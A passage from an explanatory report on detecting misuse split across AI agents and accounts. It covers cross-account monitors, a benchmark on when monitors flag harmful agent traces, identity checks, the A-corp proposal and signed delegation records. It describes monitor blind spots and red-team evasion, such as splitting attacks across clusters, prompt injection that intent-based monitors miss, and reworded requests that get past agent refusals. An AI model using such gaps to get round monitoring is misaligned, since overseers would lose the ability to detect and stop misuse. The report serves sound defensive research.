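|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better by around ten percentage points at both levels. The standard monitor also did much better than its one-in-five result in the earlier comparison, perhaps because an attack consists of many requests and here the monitor only had to refuse one of them. The results support adding a memory across accounts, but they do not suggest that a monitor without one is useless.

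A provider can catch more attacks if it accepts more false positives. With 100 times more harmless traffic, a more sensitive setting of the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to interrupt 9.01% to catch as many. The stateful monitor also detected attacks sooner. In the slowest cases, an attacker took about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Brown and colleagues counted a missed attack as lasting to its end, so some of this gain in speed comes from catching more attacks.

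Both monitors probably performed better in the test than they would in real use, for two reasons. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which makes false alerts a much bigger burden. The harmless traffic in the test also came mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks, while the monitors treated hacking exercises as prohibited, even though security consultants do similar work for paying clients. The reviewing model's instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work, so the false-positive rate for security firms could be well above the average in the table.

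Brown and colleagues next had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the monitor's scores and how it grouped their requests. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities and found two weaknesses. Pieces of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues let a request belong to several related clusters at once and ranked the stored conversations by how suspicious they were.

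Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to get round a safeguard tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, even when they change accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. Keeping a record of activity across accounts could therefore be worthwhile even if split tasks turn out to be rare.

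Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at hiding the purpose of the pieces can still conceal evidence from the monitor and complete part of a task. They also cite the GTG-1002 campaign as a case in which Anthropic found the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's report does not confirm that it found the misuse this way, so the campaign is weak support for the method.

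### When a monitor should step in

A monitor that reacts after the damage is of limited use, and one that reacts to the first ambiguous request will interrupt a lot of honest work. Pramod and colleagues aimed to measure when monitors react as well as whether they detect attacks. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 traces, including split tasks, harmless counterparts, and versions of the split tasks in which the agent refuses partway through. The largest group covers prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach the agent through a tool, for instance in an email it reads.

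They judge timing by a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one of their traces, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and passes on stolen data at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. In the split tasks, the window is typically ten messages long.

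Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them on split tasks. All four used Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, and were limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judged by the intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
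| The whole conversation, judged by the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that one model call extracts and another scores | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation raised detection from 78% to about 95%, which again supports giving monitors a memory. But all the monitors timed their flags poorly, and even the best placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. The true figures are probably lower, because Pramod and colleagues chose the most favourable threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed it in advance, the timing scores for Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

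Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps, in one case before anything harmful had happened. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent committed to it, and correcting for this brought it level with the monitor that judged actions. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

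How much an early flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. If the flag ends the conversation, a customer loses work over a step that may have been innocent. If it only opens a confidential review, as an alarm at a bank does, flagging early may be an advantage because the reviewer has time to look for the other pieces. Pramod and colleagues assume that the monitor blocks the agent, and the scores are discouraging for that purpose.

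With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. But a provider trying to trace a split task might want them, because a refused piece can be the most revealing one in a chain and the attacker may take it to another model, as one did in Talos's logs.

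An agent that follows an instruction planted through prompt injection is also an unwitting intermediary. In the prompt injection results, the monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. Judging the agent's actions instead raised the AUC to 0.985. A provider that monitors only what users ask for could therefore miss harmful work that starts elsewhere.

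All the traces in the benchmark concern a single agent, but Pramod and colleagues describe how the method would extend to several. If one company controls all of the agents, it can merge their traces into one chronological trace, in which each message between agents appears twice, once as sent and once as received. Agents that the company does not control remain black boxes. Pramod and colleagues did not test this extension, and it would not cover cases such as the invoice fraud, where the harm window never closes because the principal sends the letters without an agent.

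The benchmark has other limits. One model, Gemma, wrote all the agents' replies and the simulated tool outputs. Language models also decided where each window opens in the split tasks. Real attackers would be more inventive, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores don't show how well a monitor would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

### What a provider has to keep

A monitor can compare a request with earlier ones only if somebody has kept them. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default. But some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. Until recently, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), safety systems for these customers evaluated each interaction individually,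 a kind of monitoring that split tasks defeat.

Anthropic responded by ending the arrangement for its most capable models. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in several sessions and accounts, so the company must store data long enough to correlate them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with its model Fable 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy "will be unpopular". Many customers, especially in regulated industries, did find it hard to accept.

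Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor across requests without their staff reading the content. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta testing in November. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, also works on records that the customer stores or holds the encryption keys to. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

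These systems answer the objection that monitoring across requests must expose confidential work to the provider's staff. They also change who can follow up a warning. Anthropic sends warnings directly to the customer, whose own employees investigate. That makes sense if a thief has stolen the customer's password or an employee is misusing the service. But if the customer is the principal behind a split task, it receives the warning about its own activity. Banks, by contrast, are not allowed to tell a customer about a warning. OpenAI can itself use a warning to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff cannot read the requests to see how they fit together unless the customer shares them.

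Neither announcement makes clear whether the automated systems compare stored content across customers. Detecting a task split between two apparently unrelated customers would require that comparison. Thirty days of records may also be too few, because the Hephaestus toolkit ran for several months and a 30-day log would have held only the latest part of its activity.

### What a cluster proves

Providers have already used evidence from many accounts to uncover coordinated activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each.

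The prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, and their similarity suggested that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic needed other evidence to identify the companies organising them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies in the industry.

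Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied what a provider could learn from prompts alone. Khilar took real chat records, replaced some of the users with 50 accounts working together on distillation, and looked each week for groups of accounts with unusually similar patterns. The best monitors caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100% of the weeks in the final test, while monitors that judged each account separately had caught essentially none in earlier trials. This supports the view's central claim that some activity is visible only across accounts.

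But honest users also act alike. Students work on the same homework, and a company may run the same script from several accounts. Khilar found that harmless groups working through a public set of maths problems from three or ten accounts set off one monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as the distillation campaigns did. Adjusting the threshold cannot fully remove this problem. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then no monitor can catch the campaign more than α/π of the time. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the tolerance is 1%, the limit is 5%.

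Even when the same monitor raised a correct alarm, it flagged only 12 to 31% of the accounts in the campaign, though 94 to 100% of those it flagged were involved. Khilar calls such a group "a pointer for review, not a full list". When colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no monitor that was sensitive enough and raised few enough false alarms to be usable. On a large service, the share of colluding accounts could be far smaller.

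Split tasks may be even harder to link, because accounts in a distillation campaign tend to make similar requests, whereas a contact list, a letter and a payment page have little in common except the plan they are part of. If a monitor does group them, the provider learns only that the activities are probably related. The accounts could belong to one principal, to colleagues on an honest project, or to strangers who use the same software, and the text of their requests may not show which.

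Evidence about the people behind the accounts and evidence from the prompts can reinforce each other. In one of Khilar's experiments, the provider already knew 30% of the accounts in a campaign from other records. Starting from those, a search for similar behaviour recovered 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. The conditions were favourable because Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and assumed that the size of the campaign was known.

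## The view that someone must know who stands behind each agent

Linking several accounts does not reveal who controls them. Banning five related accounts achieves little if the principal can open five more within the hour, and Brown and colleagues accept that a determined principal could keep moving between accounts. Tracing the chain back to its start may not help either, because an investigator who finds only a made-up name and a throwaway email address has nobody to question, sue or prosecute. Supporters of identity checks therefore want somebody to establish who the customer is before the work begins, since this is much harder to do afterwards.

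A verified identity can also connect harmless-looking pieces of a task. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the contact list and the payment letter came from two accounts at Provider One, and neither contained anything a monitor would flag. If the provider had checked identity documents, it could have seen that one person had opened both accounts. This is the best argument for "know your customer" (KYC) checks as a response to split tasks, because careful splitting removes suspicious content from the requests but does not change who is making them.

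### How banks establish who a customer is

Banks in the United States must identify their customers under section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Before opening an account for an individual, a bank normally collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must then verify enough of this, for instance from a passport, to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. A bank can meet this standard and still accept a good forgery.

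Companies take more work. Before lending to one, a bank looks it up in the state register, finds out who manages it, and contacts those people to confirm that the person asking for the loan may speak for the company (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

But the managers may be acting for somebody else, and one company may own another. Banks therefore look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The international standard, Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, includes this step. US rules generally require a bank to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, plus one person who controls it. Five relatives who each hold 20% fall below that threshold, just as structured cash deposits fall below a reporting limit, so the bank may learn only the manager's name.

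A reliable register of owners would let banks check what customers tell them, but the United States has no such register for most domestic companies. As Arbel and colleagues note, Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners. Since March 2025, the Treasury has exempted companies created in the US from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government.

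Under Recommendation 10, banks are also expected to understand what a customer wants an account for and to keep checking that its activity fits that purpose. They must do more checks on higher-risk customers, such as foreign politicians, and may do fewer on low-risk ones. A bank will question a café that starts receiving large transfers from abroad, but would not question an importer for the same activity. An AI provider could apply the same reasoning. A request for a list of a supplier's customers is normal from the supplier's sales department, but odd from someone who said they wanted help with homework.

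### Checking who rents computing power

Early proposals for KYC in AI focused on companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that these companies, mostly cloud providers, check their customers, and suggests that technology firms with large computers of their own might keep similar records. It focuses mainly on the development of the most powerful models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also includes checks on buyers of computing power, as part of a plan for halting dangerous training runs. These schemes would seldom affect someone who splits a task among existing agents, because doing so does not involve training a model.

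In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The checks would have extended to beneficial owners, according to *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, a summary by the law firm Miller Chevalier. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

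The Bureau, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, argued that attackers rent servers, use them for attacks and quickly move to new ones. If they rent through a foreign reseller that keeps no record of identities, investigators may get no name even when they have the legal power to demand one. When the Bureau had earlier asked for comments, cloud companies and others said that providers usually collected an email address and a payment method but followed no common standard. Most commenters were worried about the cost, and some predicted that any rule would be ineffective because skilled attackers would evade the checks.

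The proposal appears to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

Since then, US lawmakers and officials have focused on export controls, which restrict foreign access to American technology. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, but the Act had not become law by March, when Latham & Watkins published *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A bill introduced in June would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud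 Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

In November, the Bureau issued an interim final rule to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting chips remotely (Haslam, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, 2026). Certain cloud operations now need a licence (Radar Digital, *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers*, 2026). A cloud provider can hardly follow such a rule without finding out who its customers are. But the rule is about Chinese access to advanced chips, and a fraudster who pays for a chatbot subscription does not rent any chips.

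### Checking the customers of a model

The companies that run the models deal directly with the principal or the deployer, so their checks are more relevant to split tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for defensive security work.

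Anthropic separates its customers by product. In November 2026 it released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the other version, Mythos 5.2.

This kind of vetting addresses a weakness that the GTG-1002 hackers exploited by falsely claiming to work for security firms. An application process lets the provider contact the firm an applicant names. It also gives honest security consultants a way to do work that a monitor might otherwise block.

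Vetted access only protects abilities that the provider already considers dangerous, and a principal who has split a task well may never need them. An ordinary office assistant could do every step of the invoice fraud. Verifying every customer would close this gap, but it would burden all of them and shut out some who lack the right documents.

### Checking the agents themselves

A provider may know its customer well, but a shop or bank that deals with the customer's agent normally has no access to the provider's records. Know-your-agent schemes would let outsiders establish who operates an agent and what it may do, which they often cannot do at present. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents use one key, a record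 of the key's use does not show which of them acted.

Agents are harder to identify than people. Anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and an agent may keep no memory from one session to the next. The same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so even a perfect certificate of which program is running does not guarantee how it will behave.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity framework in force covers AI agents. A draft law in Vietnam would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner or lawful manager, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identity for agents. Neither would let an outsider check whether an agent is acting within the authority its principal gave it.

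Private schemes go further. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes KYAPay, which combines verified identity details and payment information in one digital token. An agent can use the token to sign up and pay in a single step at a service it has never used.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets out a fuller scheme of five checks for agents that buy services or move money. The table applies these checks to the agent that built the payment page in the invoice fraud.

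| Check | What a firm should establish | Answer for the payment-page agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lasting identifier, the operator, and the legal person who ultimately stands behind the agent | The customer of Provider Two, under whatever name the provider verified |
| Capability | The model and its version, the tools, the tasks the agent claims to perform, and its tested limits | It can build and publish web pages |
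| Authority | The agent's mandate, account permissions, spending limits and approved counterparties, and how to revoke them | It may publish a page that collects money for the customer |
| Provenance | The instruction, data, tool calls and model version that led to an action | The customer asked for the page and supplied the account details |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, dispute what it did or put things right | The customer or Provider Two can take the page down |

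Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority, since an agent may be technically able to sign a payment without having permission to do so for a particular client. The checks should also continue after the agent starts work, because its operator may change its model, tools or suppliers. In one example, an agent that monitors financial risk buys a price feed after confirming that the seller is on an approved list and the fee is below its spending cap. It then attaches the receipt to its report. A person would have to approve a payment to a new counterparty or an unusually large payment.

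*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version of this continuing review. Each deployed agent would have a profile that names an accountable owner and records the agent's configuration, permitted actions and controls. The profile would expire after a set period, and a significant change, such as a new model or wider access, could void it sooner.

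These schemes work best when the principal is honest and the agent might go wrong. In the invoice fraud, every answer in the table could be accurate, because the agent does what its principal wants and stays within its authority. Only the identity check points to the culprit, and it is only as reliable as the evidence for the name. Registration alone provides little evidence. Gong cites research on public registries that use ERC-8004, a proposed blockchain standard for agent identities. The research found that many entries were placeholders, not working agents.

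### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want to build the link between agents and people into company law. They begin by imagining someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection to that network.

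Some proponents of this view distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as actors with their own goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. When a human organiser splits a task among agents, thin identity matters most.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

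1. The human owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. A later change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The managing AI receives a private key, a secret code with which it can sign for the A-corp. The registry holds a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
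4. An agent presents its permission whenever it deals with somebody. The other party checks it against the registry in a fraction of a second and refuses anything outside its limits.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owners.

The law would treat anything an agent did with valid credentials as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a subagent had exceeded its instructions. Investigators would not have to decide whether 17 copies of an assistant are one agent or 17, or what any of them knew.

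Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on A-corp credentials voluntarily, but too few. An accident victim does not choose which agent to deal with, a dishonest agent may present false credentials, and a seller of illegal goods may prefer an anonymous customer. Other businesses would rather not check credentials closely. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration for agents that take significant actions, and to require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

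To encourage people to use A-corps, Arbel and colleagues would limit owners' liability to the value of their stake, with the usual exceptions for fraud and for companies that hold too little money. A principal could abuse this by setting up a separate A-corp with almost no money for each piece of a task. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and funding would make it expensive to create an A-corp for every agent. That expense may deter someone who needs thousands of A-corps, but the invoice fraud requires only three.

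The duty would also apply only to AI agents. A person acting on their own behalf would face no new checks, so the principal in the invoice fraud could still send the letters without credentials. An unregistered agent might pretend to be a person, and the business dealing with it would have to detect the pretence.

The argument about thick identity is more speculative. An A-corp would own the money and computing power its agents need. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and they expect badly run A-corps to go out of business. Critics might worry that A-corps would give a deceptive AI a lawful way to accumulate resources until it was strong enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues answer that authorities could at least see those resources and confiscate them. Nobody has run an A-corp, so there is no evidence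 yet for either side.

### How a principal can get round the checks

The simplest way to get around an identity check is to use somebody else's identity. A thief can open an account with stolen documents or take over a verified one. People can also willingly rent out their accounts, as some money mules do. Know-your-agent schemes have a similar problem, because a signature proves only that somebody had the right key, and that person may not be the registered operator. An operator who notices that a key has been stolen can cancel it, but by then the agent using it may have finished its part of the task.

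Nominee customers are harder to detect, because their documents are genuine. A nominee opens an account in their own name on behalf of someone who stays hidden. A principal could recruit three nominees for the invoice fraud, and each provider would have a real person on file but no record linking the three. Banks face the same difficulty with shell companies, which exist mainly to hold assets or accounts for somebody else. Like a bank, a provider could ask who controls the account, but it would often have to rely on the nominee's answer. If the nominee is a newly formed Delaware company, the state's register will not list its owners.

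Resellers put a business between the provider and the principal, so a provider can check the reseller properly and still never meet the people who use the service. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. An identity check on Megaspeed would have produced the name of a real company. The 2024 cloud proposal tried to address such cases by making US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, but that depends on resellers keeping honest records in places where US officials have little power.

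Openly downloadable models have no customer to check. The BOSSAI operator used such models for the attacks after commercial ones refused. If the model runs on rented servers, the cloud provider could still identify whoever pays for them, but a model on the operator's own machine leaves no payment record of this kind. The A-corp proposal partly covers this case, because a bank or online shop would have to refuse an unregistered agent whatever model it used. That would make it harder for a fraudster's agent to open an account or buy a service. It would not stop an agent that breaks into a network, because an intruder does not present credentials for the victim to verify.

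### Higher costs and better evidence

Supporters of KYC can defend it without claiming that it stops every determined criminal. Banks have checked identities for decades and still carry criminal money. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby whose members include global cloud companies, recognised two more modest aims in the cloud proposal, which were to help law enforcement get information and to make misuse more difficult.

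How much difficulty identity checks add depends on how many accounts the principal needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a usable false identity costs $200. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which would cost $4.8 million at that price. The three accounts in the invoice fraud would cost $600, a small expense if one large invoice gets paid. Identity checks are therefore a much stronger defence against mass operations than against a task split into a few pieces.

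Customer checks could still make a small split task easier to detect. If each new account takes money and effort to set up, the principal has a reason to put more of the pieces into each one. A monitor that tracks a single user's requests then has more of the task to examine. Customer checks and behaviour monitoring support each other in this way, as they did in Khilar's experiment with accounts already known from other records.

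The stronger part of the reply is that a principal who passes the checks with a false identity still has to leave evidence behind, such as a photograph, a phone number or a payment card. If the principal uses a nominee, the police can question that person, who may know who offered the money. This is one reason investigators take an interest in money mules who knew nothing of the crime.

A verified name is good evidence of who opened an account, weaker evidence of who used it, and no evidence of whether that person understood what the work was for. The customer on file may be as unwitting as the agents. If so, the investigator needs to know who gave the instructions, which an identity document does not show.

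## The view that every hand-off should leave a signed record

An international payment may go through several banks, and those in the middle need to know who gave the instructions, even though they may have no dealings with either the sender or the recipient. Recommendation 16 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), often called the "travel rule", therefore requires details of both parties to accompany the money. Supporters of delegation records want the same for AI agents, so that whenever one party hands work to another, a signed record of who asked for what accompanies the task.

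### The travel rule

FATF revised the recommendation in June 2025. Cross-border peer-to-peer payments above 1,000 dollars or euros must carry standard information, such as name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). The revision makes clear which institution must add this information and who must keep it unchanged as the payment moves, so that investigators know where to ask. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes.

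*Recommendation 16*, in the earlier wording reproduced by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, forbids the sending bank from executing a transfer that lacks the required details.

Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026) reports that the revision also introduces "alignment checks" to detect misdirected payments. These could stop the invoice fraud described earlier. A business that tried to pay the supplier would give its bank the supplier's name and the principal's account number. The bank would then have both facts, which neither AI provider had, and could warn the business before any money moved. This is a strong argument for passing information along, because an easy check becomes possible once one party has all the facts.

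### What a delegation record contains

A delegation record is a signed statement that one party gave another a certain task and certain authority. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, sets out the fields for a system meant for US government agencies. The main ones are:

- **Issuer:** the person or agent handing over the task.
- **Recipient:** the agent receiving it.
- **Scope:** the actions that the recipient may take.
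- **Expiry:** the time at which the authority ends.
- **Parent hash:** a short code computed from the previous record. Any change to that record, even of one letter, produces a different code.
- **Signature:** proof that the holder of a particular secret key approved the other fields.

In the original invoice fraud, the principal dealt with each agent directly. Suppose instead that the principal uses an orchestrator and the payment page passes through three hand-offs.

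| Record | Issuer | Recipient | Scope | Expiry | Parent hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal | Orchestrator | Compile contacts, draft letter, build page, publish page | Friday | None |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Page-building agent | Build page, publish page | Wednesday | Hash of record 1 |
| 3 | Page-building agent | Publishing agent | Publish page | Tuesday | Hash of record 2 |

An investigator who starts with the published page finds record 3. Its parent hash leads to record 2, which leads to record 1 and the principal. This works even if the agents do not remember the job or understand its purpose, so delegation records suit chains of unwitting intermediaries. A registry of agents could identify the publishing agent's operator, but these records also show who wanted this particular page.

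The parent hashes make it hard to alter the records afterwards. Suppose the principal changes record 1 so that it names a competitor as the issuer. The hash in record 2 no longer matches, so the principal has to change record 2 as well, which breaks the match with record 3. If the principal runs the orchestrator, forging record 2 may be easy. But the page-building agent belongs to Provider Two, and nobody can produce a new record 3 without Provider Two's key.

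Deletion can be harder to detect than alteration. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a log with the same kind of links. Their software caught every alteration they tried, but it missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

### Why authority should shrink at each step

In the table, the scope gets smaller with every hand-off. Patil makes this a rule. If $\sigma_i$ is the set of actions that record *i* permits, then

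$$\sigma_{i+1} \subseteq \sigma_i.$$

An agent can pass on all or part of its authority but cannot add to it. If the publishing agent tried to change the bank details on the page, it would exceed its authority, and a service that checked the record could refuse the change. The rule also helps distinguish a principal who ordered a harmful act from one whose agent went too far, as in Krook's scenario of a lawful goal and a criminal agent.

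Patil enforces the rule through a central service that compares each new scope with the previous one before signing. Agents cannot sign records for themselves. An automated check of about 2.7 million possible states of the system found no violation. This is good evidence for the design, but the design still depends on somebody building the service correctly and on everyone trusting it.

Narrowing is harder to enforce between companies. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company grants "customer outreach" and the next grants "send email", software cannot determine whether the second permission is narrower.

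### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, presents a working system that does without a central service. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) works as follows:

1. A person authorises a job at the start of a session. The software creates a token containing an identifier for the person, the purpose in ordinary language, and limits such as the number of hand-offs. The issuer signs it.
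2. The token travels with the task. Each agent checks it and adds an entry with the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of what it intends to do.
3. The software signs the new entry, and the agent passes the longer token on.
4. The last agent checks the whole chain before it acts.

HDP does not need a separate parent hash, because each signature covers everything that came before. In simplified notation, the signature on entry *n* is

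$$s_n = \text{Sign}(s_0, e_1, \dots, e_{n-1}, e_n),$$

where $s_0$ is the signature on the person's authorisation, and the earlier entries $e_1$ to $e_{n-1}$ include their own signatures. If someone changes an early entry, its signature and all later ones fail.

An agent that receives a token checks the version, the expiry time, the issuer's signature, the order of the entries, the signature on each entry, the number of hand-offs and the session. It can do this offline because it needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. Dalugoda says the checks take under two milliseconds for a typical chain of ten hand-offs.

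The protocol can also help expose prompt injection. If an agent follows planted instructions without adding an entry, its action has no matching record. But if the agent adds a genuine entry with a misleading summary, every check still passes.

HDP's current version has a more serious weakness for tracing a split task. Every entry is signed with the issuer's key, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a hand-off, not that the named agent took part in it. Dalugoda assumes attackers do not have this key, but in a split task the principal may be the issuer and could record hand-offs that never happened. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

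HDP also records the scope but doesn't enforce it or require it to narrow with each hand-off. The person's identifier may be a code that only the issuer can interpret, so an outsider could confirm that the chain is intact without knowing whose it is.

Dalugoda works for Helixar, the company that publishes the HDP software, and the paper reports no results from real use.

### Proving what an agent delivered

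Permission is given before the work begins, so a record of it cannot show what the agent went on to produce. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, point out that after an incident such a record leaves open which deployer's system released the exact output and whether the deployer named as handing over the task agreed to do so.

They answer the question about output with a signed receipt, a method called output attestation. The deployer's software hashes each output as it leaves, then signs the hash and details such as the time with a key the agent never holds. In the invoice fraud, the receipt would show whether customers saw the page the agent delivered or one the principal altered afterwards. It would not show that the page was harmless, because the software signs whatever the agent produces.

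Liu and Yu compare three designs for establishing whether both deployers agreed to a hand-off. In a linked list, each record contains the hash of its parent, as in the earlier table. In a Merkle chain, a single hash summarises all the earlier records, which can let someone check one of them without seeing the whole path. In a co-signed graph, both deployers must sign any hand-off between them.

The designs differ most when a thief has stolen a deployer's key. Suppose the thief uses Provider Two's key to forge a record in which the real supplier's agent orders the fraudulent payment page. A linked list or a Merkle chain accepts this record because only the receiving side has to sign it, while a co-signed graph rejects it because the supplier's side never signed.

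| Design | Who signs a hand-off between deployers | Average time to check the links | Forged parent, using the recipient's stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | Recipient | 24.3 microseconds | Accepted |
| Merkle chain | Recipient | 72.7 microseconds | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | Both | 499.2 microseconds | Rejected |

Checking the co-signed graph takes half a millisecond, about twenty times as long as checking the linked list. That seems a small delay to accept in order to protect an innocent company from being blamed because of a forged link.

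Liu and Yu also timed complete tasks in which agents called a tool and a language model wrote the answer. The tasks averaged 770.8 milliseconds without records, 813.1 with a co-signed graph, and 826.2 with a linked list. The linked list's checks are faster than the graph's, so some of the difference is probably random variation in the model's speed. Each average comes from only 30 tasks on one computer.

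The practical demands of co-signing may be a greater burden than the computation. The deployer handing over the task must be online to sign, and the hand-off fails if it does not respond. All three designs accept a forged hand-off if the deployers on both sides conspire or someone steals both their keys.

### What an audit needs besides the chain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what an investigator would need in order to reach a defensible verdict. They set out five conditions, which apply to the payment page as follows:

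- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. A note that the agent published a page is not enough without the content.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the record includes failed attempts, retries and approvals. The agent may have refused the page once and accepted it after the principal reworded the request.
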